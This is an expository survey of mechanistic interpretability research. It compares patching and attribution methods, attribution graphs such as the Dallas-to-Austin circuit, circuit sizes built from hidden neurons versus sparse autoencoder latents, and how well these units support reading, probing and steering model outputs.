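The first two steps determine what the circuit can explain. A neuron that is active whenever a verb comes next would be equally active on both inputs in a pair, so replacing its value on one with its value on the other would change nothing. The circuit would leave out this neuron, even if the model couldn't produce "are" without it, and so would explain only why the verb is plural, not why the model produces a verb.

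Researchers can rank edges in the same way, but there are far more edges than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to examine.

### Estimating what each node contributes

Activation patching is the most direct way to carry out the third step. A researcher runs the network on an input x, replaces one node's activation with its value on the paired input x′, and records the change in the score m:

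effect of node n = m(x, with n set to n(x′)) − m(x).

Patching each node requires a separate run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 hidden neurons, so patching them one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs per pair.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients:

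effect of node n ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂m/∂n.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, which run the network on each input, and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient, or how much a tiny change in each activation would affect the score. But patching often changes activations by a large amount, and the gradient may change along the way.

The three-feature network shows the problem. Let the nodes be three latents with directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, and let x contain feature 1 and x′ contain feature 2. The score, neuron 1's output minus neuron 2's, is 1 on x and −1 on x′.

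| Latent patched | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, from 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Latent 2, from 0 to 1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1 |

Turning on latent 2 puts f₁ + f₂ in the stream, so neurons 1 and 2 both output 1/2 and the score falls from 1 to 0. Attribution patching estimates only half of this fall because neuron 2 is off on x, where its gradient is zero. The estimate therefore includes the drop in neuron 1 caused by interference but not the rise in neuron 2.

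Integrated gradients corrects the estimate by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the activations on x to those on x′. Neuron 2 turns on a third of the way along, and neuron 1 turns off at two thirds. Each is therefore on for two thirds of the line, and the average gradient for latent 2 is

2/3 × (−1/2) + 2/3 × (−1) = −1.

In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, each of which needs a backward pass. Arora and colleagues use ten.

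Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to the inputs. For a transformer, this mostly means freezing the nonlinear parts at their values on x before the backward pass. These parts are the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the factor p in Swish(z) = p × z.

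At z = −2, for example, p is 0.12 and Swish outputs −0.24, so patching z to 0 would raise the output by 0.24. The true gradient at −2 is −0.09, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.18, which has the wrong sign. With p frozen, the slope is 0.12 and the predicted rise is the correct 0.24. For a single Swish function, freezing p gives the exact effect of patching z from any value to 0, but only approximates the effect of other changes. With ReLU, freezing p gives the same slope as the ordinary gradient, so RelP would repeat the −1/2 in the table.

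Gated MLPs multiply two quantities, and RelP halves the gradient that passes through each. In a product such as 3 × 4 = 12, each factor therefore gets a credit of 6. Without halving, each would get 12, for a total of 24.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two shortcuts, attribution patching and RelP, with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching's results, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. On subject–verb agreement in a small model, RelP found circuits of sparse latents that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

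### From attention heads to latents

Early circuits for language models used whole attention heads as nodes. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model has to name the person who receives the drink. This task, called indirect object identification, has since become a standard test for new methods.

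Heads and MLP blocks are few enough to patch one by one. The models Li and Subramani examined each have between 234 and 1,188 of them. But such large units may leave most of the mechanism unexplained. In two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the nodes in circuits Li and Subramani found with a version of integrated gradients. A researcher who knows that an MLP block matters still doesn't know which of its thousands of neurons are responsible. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks also differ little between tasks.

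Smaller nodes reveal more detail. For example, Ahmad and colleagues used singular directions to find separate functions inside a single attention head. Marks and co-workers (2025) built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders so that each node could be described in words. The autoencoder's reconstruction error can also be a node in these circuits if its estimated effect is large enough. Circuits built from hidden neurons don't need an error node, and Arora and colleagues dispute that latents give smaller circuits.

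### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits through a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. To make this model match the original exactly on one prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and add the transcoder's errors back as separate nodes.

With those parts fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

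edge = aₛ × w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up every linear path from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads. The incoming edges of t sum to its total input, before it passes through t's threshold. An attribution graph shows these edges between four kinds of node: input tokens, active latents, errors and candidate output tokens. No edges lead into the error nodes, so a researcher can't trace a path back beyond one.

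A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find those that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length. They then remove nodes with little influence on the output. For one prompt that called for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58. (Completeness here is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph and not from errors, so higher is better.)

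Finally, they group latents by hand into supernodes. For example, in another acronym, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. Grouping makes a graph much easier to read but relies on the researcher's judgement.

Freezing the attention patterns also limits the explanation. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". But the interesting part is why the model attended to that word, and the graph doesn't show this.

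The shorter chains that a cross-layer transcoder gives can also be misleading. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built with separate transcoders for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version merged these into latents in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the shorter graph misrepresents this process.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

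Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents both feed a group that promotes "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas, so the graph supports both of the original explanations.

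The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They fixed the groups and their labels first, then pushed the activations of one group at a time to negative values:

| Group suppressed | Group that weakened | Group largely unaffected | Claude's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | Naming a capital | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | Naming a capital | Texas | Not reported here |
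| Naming a capital | "Austin" | Not reported here | Words other than capitals |

The researchers also took the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This swap should not have produced California's capital if the model had used only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

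Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

Other teams have found similar circuits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for applying the method to open models. Using tools like these, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories found both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma-2-2B.

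Arora and colleagues rebuilt the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from hidden neurons, without a transcoder. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups like those in Claude. Changing the activations of five groups altered the model's top answer as expected, but changing those of the sixth, for the word "state", did not. The agreement across models and kinds of unit makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of one dictionary, although the researchers already knew which groups to look for. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that forms and describes such groups automatically, and tests it on the same capitals task.

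The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Across many pairs of latents, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the first latent's influence on the second in the graph and the effect of ablating the first on the second. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects diverged more with each layer, so long chains are less trustworthy than short ones.

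### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Researchers can find different circuits in the same network depending on which ablation method, score and prompts they choose. In the three-feature network, one possible circuit contains only neuron 1. The score is again neuron 1's output minus neuron 2's, and the full network scores 1 on an input with feature 1.

| Replacement for neurons outside the circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score with every neuron replaced | Faithfulness |
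|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all inputs | 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Value from an input with feature 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Value from an input with feature 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 2 is off on this input. Zero ablation leaves it off, so the circuit looks perfect without it. Replacing its activation with the average sets it to 1/3, which lowers the score and suggests that the circuit should include neuron 2. The average depends on the dataset. If only features 1 and 2 occurred, and equally often, the average would be 1/2 and faithfulness would fall to 0.5.

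The score matters in a similar way. Latents that promote naming a capital presumably raise "Austin" and "Sacramento" by similar amounts, so the gap between those two logits would hide much of the latents' contribution, while the logit of "Austin" alone would include it.

A circuit found on one prompt may not apply to others. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

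One reply is that researchers specify their question by making these choices. If they patch from an input with feature 2, they are asking why the network answers "feature 1" instead of "feature 2". Neuron 2 is relevant to that question, but not to why the network answers "feature 1" instead of "feature 3". Different circuits can then be correct answers to different questions, provided researchers state which question they asked. The choice of ablation also doesn't always change the outcome. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros, their overall conclusions held.

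Their comparison of attribution methods is harder to reconcile with this reply. They used integrated gradients and RelP to find circuits for the same tasks in the same models. The overlap between the two methods' circuits, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit, was only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks. Both methods try to estimate the effect of patching, so a difference in what they estimate can't easily explain why their circuits overlap so little.

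The network may contain backups, so that more than one circuit could work, or at least one method may be estimating the effects badly. Researchers can check for bad estimates by patching the selected nodes directly, which is practical once the list is short. The California swap avoids much of the problem because it changed the original model's answer, and that result doesn't depend on how the nodes were ranked. The swap is good evidence that Claude uses a Texas step on this prompt, but it doesn't test whether the rest of the graph is complete.

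## Which units reproduce a behaviour with the fewest parts

If two kinds of unit can both explain the same behaviour, a simple way to compare them is to count the nodes in the smallest faithful circuit built from each. The main dispute is whether sparse latents give smaller circuits than neurons, and much of it depends on which coordinates count as neurons.

### Latents against stream coordinates

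In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared circuits of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with circuits of neurons on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, ranked the latents with integrated gradients, and measured the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes. They then repeated the procedure with neurons as nodes.

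| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that explain most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

Removing the circuits gave a similar result. Ablating a few latents eliminated the models' performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

However, a footnote in the paper defines a neuron as any direction along a coordinate axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. The "neurons" in the table are coordinates of the same vectors that the SAEs reconstruct, which this report calls stream coordinates. The comparison therefore shows that latents outperform largely arbitrary axes, but not how they compare with the hidden neurons inside the MLPs.

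### Two hundred hidden neurons

Arora and colleagues added hidden neurons to the comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B and the same four agreement tasks:

| Position of the verb | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | The parents | are |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
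| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

They found and tested circuits for each task with the procedure from the previous section. The latents came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. This removed most of the advantage of latents, which still needed somewhat fewer nodes. Ranking nodes with RelP instead closed the remaining gap between hidden neurons and the latents of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. About 200 hidden neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 (32 layers of 14,336), then reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The attention heads keep running during this test and don't count towards the 200.

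The distribution of attribution scores helps explain why the circuits are so small. The method adds the highest-scoring nodes first, so a few nodes with very high scores can account for most of the effect. Hidden neurons had a wider spread of scores and more extreme values than the other coordinates. Their high scores were also distributed fairly evenly over the layers, whereas those of MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two. One would expect this if features line up better with a privileged basis.

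The ranking held under several changes to the setup. In one, Arora and colleagues scored the nodes without a paired sentence, by comparing each activation with zero. Hidden neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other representations. They also did so when the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros instead of averages. The unpaired test still differed from ordinary text, because the sentences came from the same templates and the score was still the gap between the singular and plural verb.

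The results for neurons are slightly weaker in Gemma 2. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits built from hidden neurons were again about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, but Arora and colleagues describe the neurons as competitive with SAEs while only approaching their performance. Increasing the SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference to circuit size, so a shortage of latents probably doesn't explain why the SAEs have no large lead. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with 16,000 latents.

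Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a layer hold more features without making its activations denser. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have gated MLPs but Pythia doesn't, so hidden neurons may do less well in older models.

### Steering the capitals circuit

One test outside grammar is the circuit for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five likeliest tokens, which gave the 257 neurons mentioned earlier. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many tokens. Those neurons probably reveal little about capitals, but the model may still need them, so 257 is not a full count of the neurons the answer depends on.

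Of the 23 neurons chosen for their descriptions, only two represented Texas and only two Dallas. Each group was steered by multiplying its activations by a separately chosen factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model answer with capitals of other states.

A second experiment used 50 questions of the same form and a single neuron from the group for naming a capital. The neuron's automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling its activation to between zero and twice the normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

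One neuron out of hundreds of thousands can therefore control a recognisable step across many questions. This is good evidence that the neuron matters, but it differs in kind from the agreement results. Steering shows that a group of neurons can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the original behaviour the 23 or 257 neurons would reproduce by themselves.

### What the error node contains

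Marks et al. and Arora et al. both allow an SAE's reconstruction error to be a node in the circuit. The node counts as one part, but in Llama 3.1 8B it is a vector of 4,096 numbers with no interpretation.

The three-feature network shows how this can distort a count. Suppose an SAE for its stream has learned f₁ and f₂ but not f₃. When feature 3 is present, both latents stay off and the error is the whole vector f₃. Let the score be neuron 3's output minus neuron 1's, and set everything outside the circuit to zero:

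| Circuit | Nodes | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Latents 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Error node | 1 | 1 |
| Stream coordinate 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Stream coordinate 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hidden neuron 3 | 1 | 1 |

The error node ties with neuron 3 for the smallest perfect circuit, even though it consists entirely of what the SAE failed to explain.

In an earlier version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated that SAE errors made up 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. Although this share is small, performance dropped severely when they left the residual stream's error nodes out of their circuits, and adding more latents could not fully restore it. Leaving out the error nodes for MLPs and attention did less damage. In circuits built from better SAEs, errors accounted for a smaller part of the total effect, so the problem may shrink as SAEs improve.

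However, the error nodes can't do the task alone. Ablating a few latents eliminated the models' performance even with every error node in place.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma-2-2B, found that ablating the residual stream's error nodes destroyed performance on subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, but that restoring a small group of latents in the middle-to-late layers repaired it completely. In the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for this task, an error node in layer 17 feeds an important latent for plural subjects in layer 18. The errors may therefore hold an intermediate step that the model needs to compute the later latents. If so, the latents explain which verb the model chooses but don't fully explain how it identified the subject as plural.

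Error nodes can bias the comparison between SAE circuits and hidden neurons in either direction. Including one adds thousands of numbers to an SAE circuit but counts as only one node. Excluding it fixes everything the SAE missed at its average, which can make the latents look worse than they are. Description length is a fairer measure of circuit size. With 7 bits for each activation, as in the earlier GPT-2 example, identifying one of 458,752 neurons and giving its activation takes about 26 bits, so 200 neurons take about 5,200. A single error vector at the same precision takes 28,672 bits, about as many as 1,100 neurons.

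### Running the model on reconstructions

A stricter test removes the errors and passes only the reconstructions to the rest of the model. The earlier figures for GPT-4 and for an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder show how much this can worsen a model's predictions. Oldfield and colleagues also say that transcoders significantly increase the next-token loss, and warn that a poor approximation may miss details of how the original layer behaves.

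These losses are measured on text of every kind, so they don't show how much any one circuit depends on errors. A dictionary could miss rare technical terms and still represent everything the model needs to choose between "is" and "are". But researchers can't assume this, so they have to test each circuit without its error nodes. Hidden neurons leave no reconstruction error, so circuits built from them don't need this test.

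### Averages that hide failures

A circuit's average faithfulness can also make it look more reliable than it is. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* calculated faithfulness separately for each of 50,538 prompts. For a circuit with about 1,000 nodes, the mean was 0.833, but many individual scores fell far outside the range from 0 to 1. Most of these came from prompts on which the full model barely preferred either verb. If the full model scores 0.3 and the fully ablated model 0.2, for instance, a circuit that scores 0.7 has a faithfulness of

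(0.7 − 0.2) / (0.3 − 0.2) = 5.

A few such prompts can raise the mean considerably. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 prompts on which the model strongly favoured the correct verb, the mean fell to 0.526. The scores also formed two clusters. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

Marks et al. and Arora et al. reduce the first problem by averaging the model's scores before calculating the ratio, so one small denominator can't dominate. Averaging doesn't solve the second problem, because a circuit that is perfect on half the prompts and useless on the others would still score about 0.5. The nearly perfect average for 200 neurons makes widespread failure unlikely, but the spread of scores across prompts would be more informative, especially with only 40 test pairs per task.

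### How far the neuron result carries

The agreement tasks are unusually simple because each has one template, and a single property, singular or plural, determines the answer. Li and Subramani studied a wider range of tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they took the 10% of hidden neurons with the highest scores as the circuit, then looked for neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples. These shared neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit when the scores came from integrated gradients, and 4.5% when they came from RelP.

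The neurons that matter for one example may not matter for the next, and a circuit of 200 neurons for a whole task may be the exception. But circuits for different examples overlap little partly because they are large. Each contains ten percent of the neurons, or more than 20,000, and many of those probably have tiny effects that vary between examples. The shared neurons were often important, since ablating them usually reduced accuracy more than ablating random neurons did. In preliminary tests, Li and Subramani also found that circuits of latents didn't solve the problem of low overlap.

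The tie also depends on the attribution method. SAE latents were still ahead with integrated gradients, and RelP helped hidden neurons more than it helped SAEs. The comparison is still fair, because each kind of unit should be ranked by the method that suits it best. But RelP isn't always the best method. When Arora and colleagues tested it in Llama 3.1 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, it did no better than ordinary attribution patching. Both averaged 0.08, where 0 is perfect, on a measure of how far circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks fall short of perfect faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes.

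A better search might also help with latents. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* selects latents by optimising a mask over them, and reports that this works much better than ranking them by attribution. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents, a tenth of the number of neurons in the agreement circuit.

That count isn't directly comparable with the 200 neurons, because the method places SAEs only at intervals along the residual stream. If a model carries the fact that the subject is plural through 30 layers, a circuit with nodes at every layer may need 30 latents for it, while one with nodes at three layers needs only three. The smaller circuit leaves the computation between those layers unexplained. These results don't show whether a learned mask could also reduce the 200 neurons to far fewer.

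A defender of learned features could also object to comparing hidden neurons with the latents of an SAE trained on MLP outputs. Transcoder latents are a more natural comparison because they represent steps of computation, as hidden neurons do. Arora and colleagues compare their capitals circuit with one made from cross-layer transcoder latents, but the circuits come from different models and their sizes are not compared at equal faithfulness. Arora and colleagues also point out that Ameisen and colleagues selected hidden neurons by how active they were and never tried them with the same gradient-based tracing.

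A small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. One neuron separated sums ending in 1 from all others with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists. That description may be accurate for ordinary text, but it doesn't indicate the neuron's role in addition. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

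### Singular directions, parameter components and polytopes

The other units have not faced the same test in the studies described so far, but some of their results give a rough idea of scale:

| Unit | Behaviour and model | Parts used | How well they reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | Agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 | Nearly perfectly |
| SAE latents, with error nodes | Agreement, Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | Most of the performance |
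| Singular directions | Naming a recipient, GPT-2 small | roughly 3,200 | Accuracy of 0.70, against 0.79 |
| Parameter components | All text, a 67-million-parameter model | 205 per token | Loss of 3.02, against 2.71 |

Ahmad and colleagues removed 91.3% of the roughly 37,000 singular directions in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices, which leaves an estimated 3,200. This number is larger than the count of hidden neurons, but it includes attention and the neuron count doesn't, so the comparison doesn't show that explanations using singular directions need more parts.

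The parameter components from VPD had to reproduce the model's predictions on any text, which is harder than reproducing one grammatical contrast. A single behaviour might need only a few of the 205 components. However, this model is more than 100 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

Counting parts doesn't suit polytopes. At any layer, an activation vector lies in exactly one polytope, so an explanation would use one polytope per layer whatever the behaviour, and all the complexity would be in the polytope's affine map. It is also unclear what ablating a polytope would mean. A researcher could switch some neurons to the on/off states they have on another input, but then the parts of the circuit would be neurons. The polytope experiments described earlier addressed other questions.

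### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would compare hidden neurons, transcoder latents, singular directions and parameter components in the same model, at the same layers, with attention treated the same way. It would need tasks with varied wording and behaviours that depend on more than one property. For every kind of unit, the researchers would select parts both by attribution and with a learned mask, so that the choice of search method did not favour one kind.

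They would then report the number of parts needed for 80%, 90% and 95% faithfulness, along with completeness and the spread over new prompts. They would run transcoder circuits with and without error nodes. Counting the bits needed to describe each circuit, including any error vectors, would show whether a circuit with few parts also has a short description.

Training transcoders would yield a smaller explanation if their latents still reproduced the behaviour with far fewer parts than hidden neurons when error nodes were left out. If hidden neurons needed equally few parts across varied tasks, circuit size would no longer be a reason to train a dictionary, and the case for one would depend on whether people can read and use its latents more easily.

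## Which units people can read and use to steer outputs

People can read a unit if a short description predicts when it is active, and they can steer with it if changing the unit changes the output as the description suggests. Reading and steering need to be tested separately.

Templeton and colleagues ran both tests on a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in code. The latent was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on a division by zero and on invalid arguments, but not on a typo in English prose. These examples show only what activates it. To find out what it does, they gave Claude correct code and fixed the latent at three times its maximum activation, and Claude made up an error message. When they gave it code with a bug and fixed the latent at minus five times the maximum, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

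### Latents against neurons

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for latents on average. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well each description fitted the text that activated the unit, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Latents again scored significantly higher than neurons, this time neurons in the preceding layer.

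These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the unit is active (specificity), but not whether the unit is active whenever the concept is present (sensitivity). Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure without a fair sample of texts about the concept. The "starts with S" latent in Gemma-2-2B could score well on specificity even though it doesn't activate on "short".

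The latents also mostly differed from individual neurons. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

Cunningham and colleagues had reported a similar advantage in small models in 2023. Their latents were easier to describe than the model's own coordinates, PCA directions, or directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are statistically independent. Because of results like these, much of the field switched from analyzing neurons to analyzing the latents of learned dictionaries.

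### Where neurons catch up

More recent work suggests that the gap depends on which activations a researcher looks at. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared hidden neurons with transcoder latents. They kept only the most active neurons on each token, typically about 50, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

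The reason for separating the signs is that a gated neuron with an open gate roughly multiplies two readings of the stream, g and u, so its activation splits into two squares, as in a bilinear layer:

g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)².

The gate is open only when g is positive, so the activation has the same sign as u. If g = 3 and u = 2, the two terms are 6.25 and 0.25, and the neuron mainly responds to the input direction that determines u + g. If u = −2, the terms swap, and it mainly responds to the direction that determines u − g. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so one neuron can respond to two unrelated things, which a description that ignores the sign would mix together.

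Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test, in which a judge has to tell apart passages that activate different units. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations. When the passages came from each unit's whole activation range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the latents' did. The neurons' weaker activations formed several coherent clusters, as expected of polysemantic neurons. A neuron's description is therefore much more reliable when the neuron is among the most active on a token.

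One reason for the tie is that many transcoder latents nearly duplicate neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Across 13 public transcoders, these latents were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half of all latent activations in late layers. They were rare in most early layers. A typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, so it covered only some of the contexts in which the neuron responds. Templeton and colleagues found few such matches, but their dictionaries describe the residual stream halfway through a model, while a transcoder approximates a single MLP.

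### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

People can also use readable units as detectors. In sparse probing, a researcher selects a few units and trains a simple classifier on their activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and compared the resulting classifiers with ones that used the model's raw activations.

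Researchers imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then applies it to test data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would choose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

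Some latents detected a concept well but had misleading descriptions. One picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Another latent responded to mentions of living rooms and had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French, because the latent was inactive on the French phrase.

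Latents did better on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that many of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression on the raw activations revealed the same problem, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because a classifier that uses only one number is less able to fit labelling mistakes.

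Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the probing tasks with their thresholded neurons, which matched or beat transcoder latents in all eight comparisons. The tasks on which latents did better mostly involved detecting particular two-word phrases. On a larger set of 1,500 such phrases, the neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. But in the passage that most activated each chosen unit, latents were responding to the right phrase 75.6% of the time and neurons almost never. A unit can therefore separate the examples in a test set almost perfectly without representing the concept being tested.

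### Good detectors can steer badly

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on the same concepts. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and drew 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept they produced 72 texts that express it and 72 that don't. The simplest way to turn these into a direction is difference-in-means:

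w = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it.

The dot product of a vector w with an activation vector works as a detector, and adding a multiple of w to the residual stream steers the model.

In the steering test, Wu and colleagues gave the model general instructions and added the direction while it responded. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

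| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
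| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Using labelled texts to choose the latent greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table.

Part of the explanation may be geometric. Suppose a network writes a concept of strength s along (1, 0) and an unrelated property of strength n along (1, 1). The activation vector is then (s + n, n). The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives exactly s, so its direction is (1, −1). But

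(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1),

so adding the detector's direction strengthens the concept by 2 and weakens the unrelated property by 1. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore be a poor one for writing it. An SAE avoids this particular problem because it has separate encoder and decoder directions for each latent.

### Choosing better latents

Wu and colleagues attribute some of the SAEs' poor performance to the published descriptions, which tend to name single words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They then removed rare tags, as well as latents that seemed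 unlikely to steer well, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum.

Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents brought scores close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, and several forums matched it, but prompting still did better. Removing the filter for steering ability made only a modest difference. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, because a latent can correlate with a topic without affecting the output. On these pairs, correctly interpreting a latent was a good guide to how it would steer the output.

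But the comparison with LoRA is weak. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Their tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the published descriptions. They reply that the latents also closed most of the gap with prompting in the rating for including the concept, while latents with published descriptions did not.

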